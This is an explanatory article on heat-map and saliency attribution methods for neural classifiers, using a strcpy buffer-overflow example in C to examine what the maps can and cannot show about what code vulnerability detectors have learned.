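# Saliency and heat-map attribution as evidence of what neural classifiers have learned

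## Heat maps and the claims drawn from them

A heat map colours the parts of a neural network's input according to how much each contributed to the output. These parts may be the pixels of a photograph or the words, lines or bytes of a program. Researchers draw heat maps for networks that name the object in a photograph, read medical scans, or search programs for security holes or malicious code. Nobody can tell why a network gave an output by reading the millions of numbers inside it, but a heat map seems to show the reason. If the colour falls on a cat's ears, people conclude that the network has learned what ears look like, but this conclusion depends on several assumptions, each of which can be false.

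### From a class score to a map

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network receives labelled examples, and a procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that brings the output closer to the label. A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog", or "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable". *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) gives the standard description for images, in which the input is a grid of pixel values and the output is a list of scores, one per class. A last step usually rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, like probabilities.

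The usual rescaling step is the softmax. If $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, its probability is $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$, with the sum taken over all classes. Heat-map methods mostly use $S_c$, the score before the softmax, because a class's probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall. For example, if two classes have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.88. If the second score falls to −2, the first probability rises to about 0.98, even though the first score is unchanged. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason for using $S_c$ in a companion technique, which generates an image that maximises a class score, and they computed their heat maps from the same score.

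Those maps use the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the class score would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. Simonyan and colleagues start from a simple case in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but a weighted sum approximates it near any given image, and the gradient supplies the weights. Colouring each pixel by the size of its slope produces a saliency map, the older name for a heat map. Some later explainers (methods that compute such scores) multiply or average the gradient, and others do not use it.

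These methods all return an attribution, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define as a list of numbers that divides the credit or blame for a single prediction among the parts of the input. They distinguish attribution from interpretability, which is a property of a whole model, and from explanation, which also covers rules, comparable examples and "what if" cases. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses looser, everyday language, describing a pixel with a steep slope as one the network is "looking at". The phrase is convenient, but a person who looks at an ear usually recognises it as an ear, and a steep slope does not imply that the network does.

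Heat maps are simplest to evaluate for classifiers, because there is only one output to explain. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) points out that when a model writes text, each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Asking which parts led to an output can then mean several different things, each with a different answer.

### A region is not a feature

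The colour on a heat map marks a region of one input, such as a group of pixels or a line of code. A learned feature is a property that training has made the network respond to wherever it appears. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses a cat's ears to illustrate how naturally people move from the first to the second. The coloured region does contain ears, but it also contains a pointed outline, some fur, and a sharp contrast between a dark head and a bright wall, and it is near the top of the picture. The network may respond to any of these, or to a mixture that nobody has a word for. The heat map gives only a number for each pixel, and the person looking at it supplies the name "ears".

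The gap is easier to see in programs, because a programmer can define the named property exactly. The C function `strcpy` copies a string from one place in memory to another without checking whether the destination has room. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the resulting flaw, in which a program copies an input without verifying that it fits. The following function, modelled on one of the entry's examples, has that flaw.

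```c
void save_name(char *name) {
    char buf[24];
    strcpy(buf, name);
    log_entry(buf);
}
```

A name of 24 or more characters runs past the end of `buf`, because C needs one more byte to mark the end of a string. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may crash the program or let an attacker run their own code.

Now suppose that a vulnerability detector, a classifier that labels functions as vulnerable or not, flags `save_name`. An explainer puts its deepest colour on `strcpy`. A programmer sees a textbook mistake under the colour and concludes that the network has learned to recognise unchecked copying. The function really is vulnerable, and the coloured line is where the overflow happens. The conclusion about the network still needs four premises:

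1. The map depends on what training put into the weights.
2. The highlighted parts drive the output.
3. What matters in those parts is the property that the reader names.
4. The same holds on other inputs.

Leavitt and Morcos complain that researchers too often assume without checking that a method faithfully represents the model and that single examples represent the phenomenon they illustrate. The first assumption covers roughly premises 1 and 2, and the second is premise 4. The step from a region to a named property needs its own premise.

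### How each premise can fail

A heat map can fail to depend on a network's training because the explainer computes its scores from both the network and the input, and the input can dominate. An edge detector, a filter that traces outlines, will draw a recognisable cat from a photograph of a cat with no network involved. An explainer that behaved much like an edge detector would draw the same cat for a trained network and for one with random weights. Leavitt and Morcos add that edges also draw people's attention, so such a map looks sensible whatever the network does. The counterpart in code would be an explainer that favours rare words. It would highlight `strcpy`, which is rare among brackets and semicolons, even in an untrained network.

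A map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong parts. Perhaps the detector's output depends on the declaration `char buf[24]`, and deleting the `strcpy` call would not change the verdict. Or perhaps either line is enough by itself. Deleting one would then have no effect, but deleting both would flip the verdict, so there is no single answer to whether `strcpy` "drives" the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace the difficulty to a general assumption behind heat maps, which they record without endorsing, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Unchecked copying does not fit this assumption well, because the danger comes from the small array and the unlimited copy together. The word "drive" also makes a causal claim. According to Sarpong and Commey, most attribution methods compute associations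 relative to a chosen reference, and these are causal effects only under further assumptions that people rarely state.

The strcpy conclusion is most exposed at the third premise. Grant that the coloured line does drive the output. The network might respond to the name `strcpy` in any setting, to the letters "str", or to the presence of some library call or other. Compare a second version of the function:

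```c
void save_name(char *name) {
    char buf[24];
    if (strlen(name) >= sizeof buf) return;
    strcpy(buf, name);
    log_entry(buf);
}
```

Adding a length check before the copy leaves the copy itself unchanged but prevents an overflow. A network that responds only to the copy function's name would flag both versions, while a network that recognises unchecked copying would flag only the version without the check. The two networks could produce the same heat map for that version, because part of what makes the copying unchecked is the absence of a test, and a heat map can't colour tokens that aren't in the code.

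A heat map covers one function. Someone who says that a network recognises unchecked copying is also predicting how it will handle functions with different names, hand-written loops that copy characters without `strcpy`, and code from other projects. *VISION* (2025), a paper on making detectors more robust, gives an example of how that prediction might fail. A variable called `mode` appears in harmless training code, where its value comes from a trusted source. A detector may learn to treat the variable's presence as a sign of safety, and then miss the case in which `mode` comes from outside and the program uses it to pick an entry from a table without a bounds check. The presence of `mode` is a shortcut, meaning a property that goes with the label in the training data but is not what the task is about.

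Because the map would have looked the same in any case, it does not support the conclusion that the network recognises unchecked copying. The network may still recognise it perfectly well, since a false premise does not make the conclusion false.

Haque, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks*, examined the attribution for one function from the Chrome browser, a text converter that their detector had correctly flagged. The five highest-scored elements were two parameter types, the declared type of a variable, the function's name and its return type, `static void`. Several of the highest-scored links between elements follow a state variable through the code. The paper judged this consistent with how a human reviewer might reason, and inferred that "the model does not rely on spurious correlations". The links through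 the state variable fit that reading fairly well, but the function's name and return type fit it badly because either could serve as a shortcut. The paper also generalizes from a single function to the whole model.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between faithfulness, which is how accurately an interpretation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. A heat map that convinces a programmer is plausible, but the property that matters here is faithfulness. They imagine a system that colours random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People who use this system would make better decisions because the nicer-looking maps go with the correct answers, even though the colours have no connection with how the model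 decided. They consider it worse if a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation of that prediction.

They conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the interpretation. They also rule out comparison with human-made answer keys, because an answer key records what the model ought to do. In the strcpy case, the programmer's sense of recognition comes from knowing C, and it would be just as strong if someone had added the colour by hand. Because any summary of a complicated process loses something, they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

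Whether a network uses a feature is a separate question from whether that feature is the right one for the task. In *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) compare the lines that an attribution scores highest with the lines recorded as vulnerable. In one of their illustrations, the detector correctly flags a function whose flaw is on line 4, but the high scores fall on lines 3 and 5. They take this as a fault in the detector, which is reasonable if the map is faithful, meaning that it shows what the detector used. If it is not, the detector may have relied on line 4 and the explainer missed it. The mismatch alone is not enough to tell which happened. Agreement is no easier to interpret, since an explainer that highlighted every suspicious-looking call would often match the record, whatever the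 network used. A faithful map of a bad detector ought to look wrong, so an auditor who hopes to catch a network relying on, say, a programmer's indentation habits needs a map that is both faithful and implausible.

### Three ways to give a program to a network

Unlike a photograph, which is already a grid of numbers, a program must be converted into numbers before a network can process it. The method of conversion determines what each coloured part of a heat map represents, and therefore what a reader might be able to name.

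The program enters the classifier as text split into tokens. In the now common method, which Pintore and colleagues describe, a tokeniser merges characters that often occur together into longer pieces, numbers each piece from a fixed vocabulary, and splits any unfamiliar word into the largest pieces in that vocabulary. `strcpy` may therefore become two tokens, only one of which is coloured on the heat map. Pintore and colleagues score each line by adding up its token scores, so a long line can outrank a short one just because it is longer.

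Older systems reworked the text more heavily. *VulDeePecker* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2018) picks out a library call such as `strcpy`, collects the statements connected with its arguments, even from different functions, and discards the rest. It then renames the programmer's own variables and functions to `VAR1`, `FUN1` and so on, but keeps library names. For a call like `strcpy`, which takes nothing directly from outside the program, the collected statements are those that can affect its arguments, and the call always comes last. Sequences that are too long or too short are cut or padded at the front, so the call stays last. A heat map that highlights `strcpy` in one of these sequences therefore cannot show whether the classifier relied on the call's name or its final position.

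A program graph shows structure that text order hides. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) introduced a detector that classifies whole functions from graphs of their code. In the version that Haque and colleagues use, the nodes are program elements such as identifiers and expressions. Typed edges record how the elements nest, in what order they can run and where their values travel. The length check in the second `save_name` would appear as a condition linked to the copy that it controls, so the graphs of the two versions would differ in their connections. Scores can be assigned to nodes or to edges. But a graph network passes information between neighbours, and after the two rounds in this design, the network's representation of the `strcpy` node also reflects nodes two steps away. Part of the node's score comes from a weight that the network assigns after those rounds, so a high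 weight may reflect the neighbours as much as the call itself.

**Bytes drawn as images.** Malware analysts often have only the executable file, not the source code. In *Malware Images*, Nataraj reads this file as a string of 8-bit numbers and converts it to a greyscale image, row by row, with each number setting the brightness of one pixel. Nataraj observed that programs from the same malware family tend to look alike in layout and texture, so an image classifier can sort them. The method does not require running the program or translating it back into instructions. In *Malware Classification from Binary Images Using Machine Learning*, Lima and Gondim (2026) review 69 studies of this approach from 2019 to 2026.

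Highlighted regions are hardest to connect to features when the image is made from the bytes of a program file. Pixels side by side are neighbouring bytes, but pixels one above the other are a whole row apart in the file and touch only because of the chosen image width. A call to `strcpy` takes up only a few bytes of machine code. An analyst can't recognise a bright patch on sight, as they could an ear in a photograph, and has to work out which parts of the file it covers, then whether those parts hold instructions, text, an icon or padding.

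## How gradient-based maps are computed

An explainer treats a network as a function $f$ of its input numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, where $f(x)$ is one class score, such as a detector's score for "vulnerable". Most explainers start from the gradient of $f$, but they differ in where they evaluate it and what they do with it afterwards. These differences can give the same token a score of 0 under one explainer and 0.5 under another.

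### The plain gradient

The weighted sum that Simonyan and colleagues use to approximate a network near one image is its first-order Taylor expansion. For any input $z$ close to $x$,

$$f(z) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\,(z_i - x_i).$$

Pixel $i$ gets the value $|\partial f(x)/\partial x_i|$. A pixel in a colour image has three slopes, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest absolute value. The network first calculates its score $f(x)$ layer by layer. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, then works back from the score to the input, using the chain rule to multiply the slopes of successive layers. A single backward pass gives the slope of every pixel, so the map takes little computation.

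Taking the absolute value of the slopes discards their sign. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain in *SmoothGrad* why this often helps. Brightening a white ball on a dark background raises the score for "ball", while brightening a dark ball on a white background lowers it, yet both balls matter equally. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits, because they are always white on black in the standard dataset. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the slopes at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

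A more serious problem with the plain gradient, called saturation, is that it can give no credit to an input that the output depends on. Most image networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. When a ReLU's input is negative, its slope is 0, so no gradient passes back through it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a tiny network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient gives $x$ no credit, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

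### Gradient times input

The next method multiplies each slope by its input value, $a_i = x_i \, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. If the score is a weighted sum, this product is exactly what entry $i$ adds to the total. For other networks, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a straight-line estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

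The resulting pictures look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white in the image produces an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. A pixel whose value is 0 always gets a score of 0, however much it affects the network's output. If black is stored as 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network classifies the ball correctly.

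Multiplying by the input doesn't fix saturation, because any number times a slope of 0 is 0. The straight-line estimate can also be badly wrong just after a slope changes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a single unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. Gradient times input gives $x$ a contribution of 0 just below $x = 10$ and slightly more than 10 just above it, even though the output has barely risen above 0.

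### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients avoids relying on the slope at one point. It takes a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for "nothing there", and collects the gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

With a black image as the baseline, $\alpha = 0$ is black, $\alpha = 1$ is the photograph and $\alpha = 0.5$ is the photograph at half brightness. The integral is the average slope along the way, and the factor in front is the distance that entry $i$ travels. In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points:

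$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300 points, and 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

The scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

This property is called completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since slopes multiplied by distances add up to the total change. It also provides a practical check, because if the scores don't add up to roughly the right total, the calculation needs more points.

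Completeness belongs to a list of axioms, properties that Sundararajan and colleagues think an attribution ought to have. They turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that separated a bad explainer from a badly behaved network or an unnatural test image. The others are:

- Sensitivity(a): if the input and the baseline differ in one entry and give different outputs, that entry gets a score other than 0.
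- Sensitivity(b), or "dummy": an entry that the function does not depend on gets a score of 0.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged.
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two entries never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

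The plain gradient fails sensitivity(a), as the saturated network showed. Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to show that methods which integrate gradients along some path from baseline to input are the only ones that always satisfy sensitivity(b), implementation invariance, linearity and completeness. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry.

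Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that Integrated Gradients is not the only acceptable method, because an average over several paths can also satisfy the whole list of axioms. One such average is the Shapley value, which adds the input entries one at a time in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

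### Two tokens, either of which is enough

Suppose a detector flags any function that contains `strcpy` or `sprintf`, another C function that can write more text than the destination holds. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the function contains `strcpy` and 0 if it does not, and let $x_2$ do the same for `sprintf`. The detector's score is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\, x_1 + x_2),$$

which is 1 if either call is present and also if both are. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network of this form. Now take a function that contains both calls, so the input is (1, 1).

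Near (1, 1), the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is close to 2 and the score stays at 1. Slightly changing either entry does not affect the score, so the gradient and gradient times input are 0 for both tokens.

Removing `strcpy` leaves $f(0, 1) = 1$, and removing `sprintf` leaves $f(1, 0) = 1$. The score doesn't change in either case, so a method that deletes one token at a time also gives both tokens 0. Deleting both would lower the score to 0.

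For Integrated Gradients with baseline (0, 0), both entries equal $\alpha$ at each point on the line, so the score there is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The slope for each entry is 1 up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 beyond it, which averages to 0.5. Each entry goes from 0 to 1, so each token gets 0.5, and the total of 1 equals $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$. With only 20 points, and counting the slope at the corner as 0, each token gets 0.45 and the total is 0.9. With 100 points the total is 0.98.

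These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The gradient shows whether a slight change to a token would move the score. Deletion shows whether the score would fall if that token alone were missing. Integrated Gradients divides the total rise in score from the empty function to this one among its tokens. A programmer who wants to know whether removing the `strcpy` call will clear the warning needs the deletion result, but that result would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the detector responds to `strcpy` at all.

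The gradient and deletion happen to agree at (1, 1), but at (0.6, 0.6) the gradient is still 0, while setting either entry to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. The results change again if the detector needs both tokens, which the product $x_1 x_2$ represents:

| Scores for the two tokens at (1, 1) | Either is enough: $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | Both are needed: $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
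| Deleting one token | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Integrated Gradients produces the same scores for two detectors that follow opposite rules. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between inputs or the logic the network uses.

The plain gradient is sometimes the better choice. *Neutaint* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trains a small network to imitate a program by predicting the values of chosen variables from the bytes of the program's input. It then uses the gradient to find which bytes would change those variables if altered. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros would give 0 to any byte whose current value is 0, even if the gradient there is large. The paper describes Integrated Gradients as essentially gradient times input, which is right for a weighted sum but not for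 the two-token detector, where Integrated Gradients gives 0.5 and gradient times input gives 0.

### What counts as nothing

Integrated Gradients depends on the baseline as much as on the input. If the baseline for the two-token detector is (1, 0), a function that already contains `strcpy`, both tokens get an attribution of 0. Completeness still holds because the detector's score is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so the attributions must sum to 0.

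Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to 0, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole output. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, because a photograph of a microscope with a few carefully chosen, invisible changes might score 0 for "elephant", but a map computed from it could show traces of the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both meet these conditions, though black tends to give cleaner outlines. But black brings back the problem of the black ball, since the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is 0 wherever the input equals the baseline.

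Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to decide first what they want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits they use an image of zeros, because that is the background of the images. DNA has no blank letter, so one of their options is to compare each sequence with several shuffled copies of itself and average the results.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues moved from one photograph to another so similar that a person could not tell them apart, and found that the slopes for a single pixel swung sharply along the way. They suspected that much of the speckle was meaningless local variation, so they averaged it out. SmoothGrad makes $n$ noisy copies of the input, computes the map $M$ for each, and takes the mean:

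$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel value range worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The same averaging also works with Integrated Gradients and other gradient methods.

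"Worked best" means that the maps looked better to the researchers, who inspected 200 images and noted that they had no correct answers for comparison. Their explanation of the speckle was a conjecture, and they acknowledged that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision. If so, SmoothGrad makes the map look more plausible but less faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) raises the separate objection that the added noise can push pixels outside their valid range, so some of the averaged gradients come from impossible images. According to the paper, this accounts for as much as 12.62 per cent of the noise.

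SmoothGrad also does not fix saturation. In the two-token example with $\sigma = 0.2$, the noise brings the sum below 1 in only about 1 of every 5,000 copies, so each token gets a score of about 0.0002.

### Changing the backward pass

Some explainers leave the input alone and change how the signal travels back through the network. Guided backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes the rule at each ReLU. Suppose the ReLU received $z$ on the way forward and a signal $g$ arrives from the layer above on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes $g$ on if $z$ is positive. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, passes $g$ on if $g$ itself is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both:

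$$g_{\text{passed}} = g \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[g > 0],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The idea is to keep only what pushes the score up, and the pictures are clean and detailed.

Guided backpropagation does not compute the gradient of the score. For example, the two-token detector can be written as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ or as $(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, and both networks give the same output for every input. At (1, 1), however, guided backpropagation gives each token 0 in the first network and 1 in the second. In the second network's true gradient, a negative signal through the ReLU cancels the direct signal from $x_1 + x_2$, but guided backpropagation discards the negative signal. The method has also done badly in tests that replace trained weights with random ones.

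**Layer-wise relevance propagation.** Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the class score as a quantity to hand back through the network. Let $a_i$ be the output of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ the weight on its connection to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ what it sends there. If unit $j$ holds relevance $R_j$, the basic rule shares it out in proportion to what each unit sent:

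$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)}\, R_j.$$

A unit with relevance 1 that received 3 from one neighbour and 1 from another passes 0.75 back to the first and 0.25 to the second. The constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the denominator away from 0. *What is relevant in a text document?* states the principle behind the rule, which is that the relevance in every layer adds up to the class score. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it.

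LRP is a family of rules, and users combine them. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the rule above in the last layers, with $\varepsilon = 1$, and a different rule in the convolutional layers. Pintore and colleagues use AttnLRP, a version for transformers, the type of network used in most recent code models.

Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that in a ReLU network the basic rule gives exactly gradient times input, provided that the denominators include the bias terms (the constants that each unit adds to its sum) and $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0. Each unit's output appears in the denominator at one layer and in the numerator at the next, so it cancels, leaving the input multiplied by the gradient. The basic rule therefore gives 0 and 0 for the two-token detector.

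**DeepLIFT.** Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to handle saturated units. It runs the network on the input and on a reference, which serves as the baseline, and records the difference $\Delta$ between the two runs at every unit. It replaces slopes with multipliers. For a ReLU under the Rescale rule, the multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input, $\Delta y / \Delta z$. For the weighted sums between ReLUs, the multipliers are the weights. Multiplying them back through the layers, as the chain rule does with slopes, gives the contribution of each input.

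In the first version of the two-token detector, the ReLU's input goes from 1 at the reference (0, 0) to −1 at (1, 1), and its output goes from 1 to 0. The multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input, −1 / −2 = 0.5. The two minus signs in the backward pass cancel, so each token gets 0.5. Integrated Gradients gives the same values, but this method needs only one backward pass. The contributions always add up to the change in output, a property called "summation-to-delta" here and completeness in Integrated Gradients.

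In an early test, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise artificial DNA sequences that contained both GATA and CAGATG, two short patterns. On the sequence they show, DeepLIFT highlights both patterns, while gradient times input misses GATA. Because they had planted the patterns, this is better evidence than a plausible-looking heat map of a photograph, although the network may not have needed every letter of each pattern.

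DeepLIFT does not satisfy implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks that give equal outputs everywhere:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At (3, 1), with reference (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network and 2 and −1 for the second. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The Rescale results differ because ratios of finite changes, unlike slopes, don't generally obey the chain rule. Someone who wants to know what a detector's output depends on should get the same answer however its layers are arranged, but someone studying its internal workings might want the answer to reflect that arrangement.

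The Rescale rule also gives all the credit for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ to the smaller entry. Sundararajan and colleagues accept this result from their own method, but Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading because both entries matter. Their RevealCancel rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the rule as averaging the effect of the positive part before and after the negative part is added. For this function, RevealCancel gives each entry half the credit, as the Shapley value does.

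### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass before it reaches the input. It applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last convolutional layer because they expect its filters to respond to parts of objects while the grid still keeps track of position. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the response of filter $k$ in cell $(i, j)$ of a grid with $Z$ cells. The method first averages the slopes over each feature map to get one weight per filter, then adds up the weighted maps:

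$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The ReLU removes cells whose total is negative, since these probably belong to other classes.

In VGG-16, a standard image network, the Grad-CAM grid is only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel square of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which produces the soft edges of a Grad-CAM blob. In an image made from a program file, one such cell would span 16 rows of bytes from separate stretches of the file.

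Grad-CAM has the advantage that its map depends clearly on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got a map for "cat" that covered only the cat and a map for "dog" that covered only the dog, while the two maps from guided backpropagation were almost identical. They also drew boxes around the highlighted regions and compared them with boxes drawn by people. The error rate was 56.5 per cent, against 61.1 per cent for the plain gradient, with misclassified photographs counted as errors for both. This measures how well a map finds the object, so a map that correctly showed a network recognising boats by the water around them would score badly. To recover fine detail, they multiplied the enlarged map by the output of guided backpropagation and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

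### The methods used for comparison

Occlusion, used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), needs no gradient. It covers part of an image and records how the classifier's output changes, so the score of part $i$ is $f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$. This takes one run of the network per part. For the two-token detector, both tokens score 0.

LIME makes many altered copies of the input, usually with random parts missing, and runs the network on each. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the network's outputs based on which parts are present, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum are the parts' scores. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that if all the copies fall within the flat region around the input, LIME will miss an effect just as the gradient does.

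SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is based on the Shapley value. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. Part $i$ then gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

with the sum taken over all sets that leave out part $i$. In the two-token example, whichever token comes first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 on average. The number of sets grows too fast for an exact calculation on a real input, and programs have to estimate the sum. The user also has to decide what "absent" means. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between filling the gap with reference values and filling it with values that usually accompany the parts still present. The two can disagree whenever the parts are related, as the tokens of a program nearly always are.

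At each layer, a transformer computes a set of attention weights for every token. Each set adds up to 1 and determines how much information the token takes from each of the others. Several units called heads do this in parallel. Pintore and colleagues turn the weights into token scores by adding them up over all the heads of one layer. This calculation uses neither a gradient nor a class, so the scores are the same for "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable". The weights also cover only one of the routes by which a token can affect the output.

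### From token scores to line scores

These formulas assume that it makes sense to change an input entry slightly. Making a pixel a little brighter gives another image, but code doesn't work like that. A tokeniser might give `strcpy` the number 4310, but token 4311 could be a bracket or a piece of a comment, so a slope with respect to that number is meaningless. The network's first step is to look up an embedding for each token, a list of several hundred numbers that training has adjusted, and explainers take gradients with respect to those. If $e_{t,d}$ is number $d$ in the embedding of token $t$, and $e'$ is the baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the token the sum over its embedding:

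$$a_t = \sum_d (e_{t,d} - e'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)}{\partial e_{t,d}}\, d\alpha.$$

Completeness still holds, so the token scores add up to $f(e) - f(e')$. The plain gradient has no such total to preserve. Researchers commonly score each token by the norm of its gradient, which is never negative, or by the dot product of its gradient and embedding, which may be positive or negative.

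Because the vocabulary is fixed, almost every point on the line between two embeddings corresponds to no token. The midpoint between padding and `strcpy`, for example, is a list of numbers that the network never received in training. The gradients that Integrated Gradients averages therefore come almost entirely from inputs that are not programs. The noisy copies in SmoothGrad have the same problem. The arithmetic is still correct, but the scores depend partly on how the network behaves on inputs that nobody trained or tested it on.

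Choosing a baseline is also harder than it is for images. Pintore and colleagues mention a sequence of padding tokens, which normally fill out short functions to a fixed length. Networks usually ignore padding, so treating it as code gives them an input unlike those they were trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zeros. They admit that this is not a valid text input, but defend it because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. In their translation system, they leave the markers for the start and end of the sentence in place. A third option is the mask token, which replaced hidden words in the early training of many models. Those models have therefore been trained on it, though seldom on sequences that contain nothing else.

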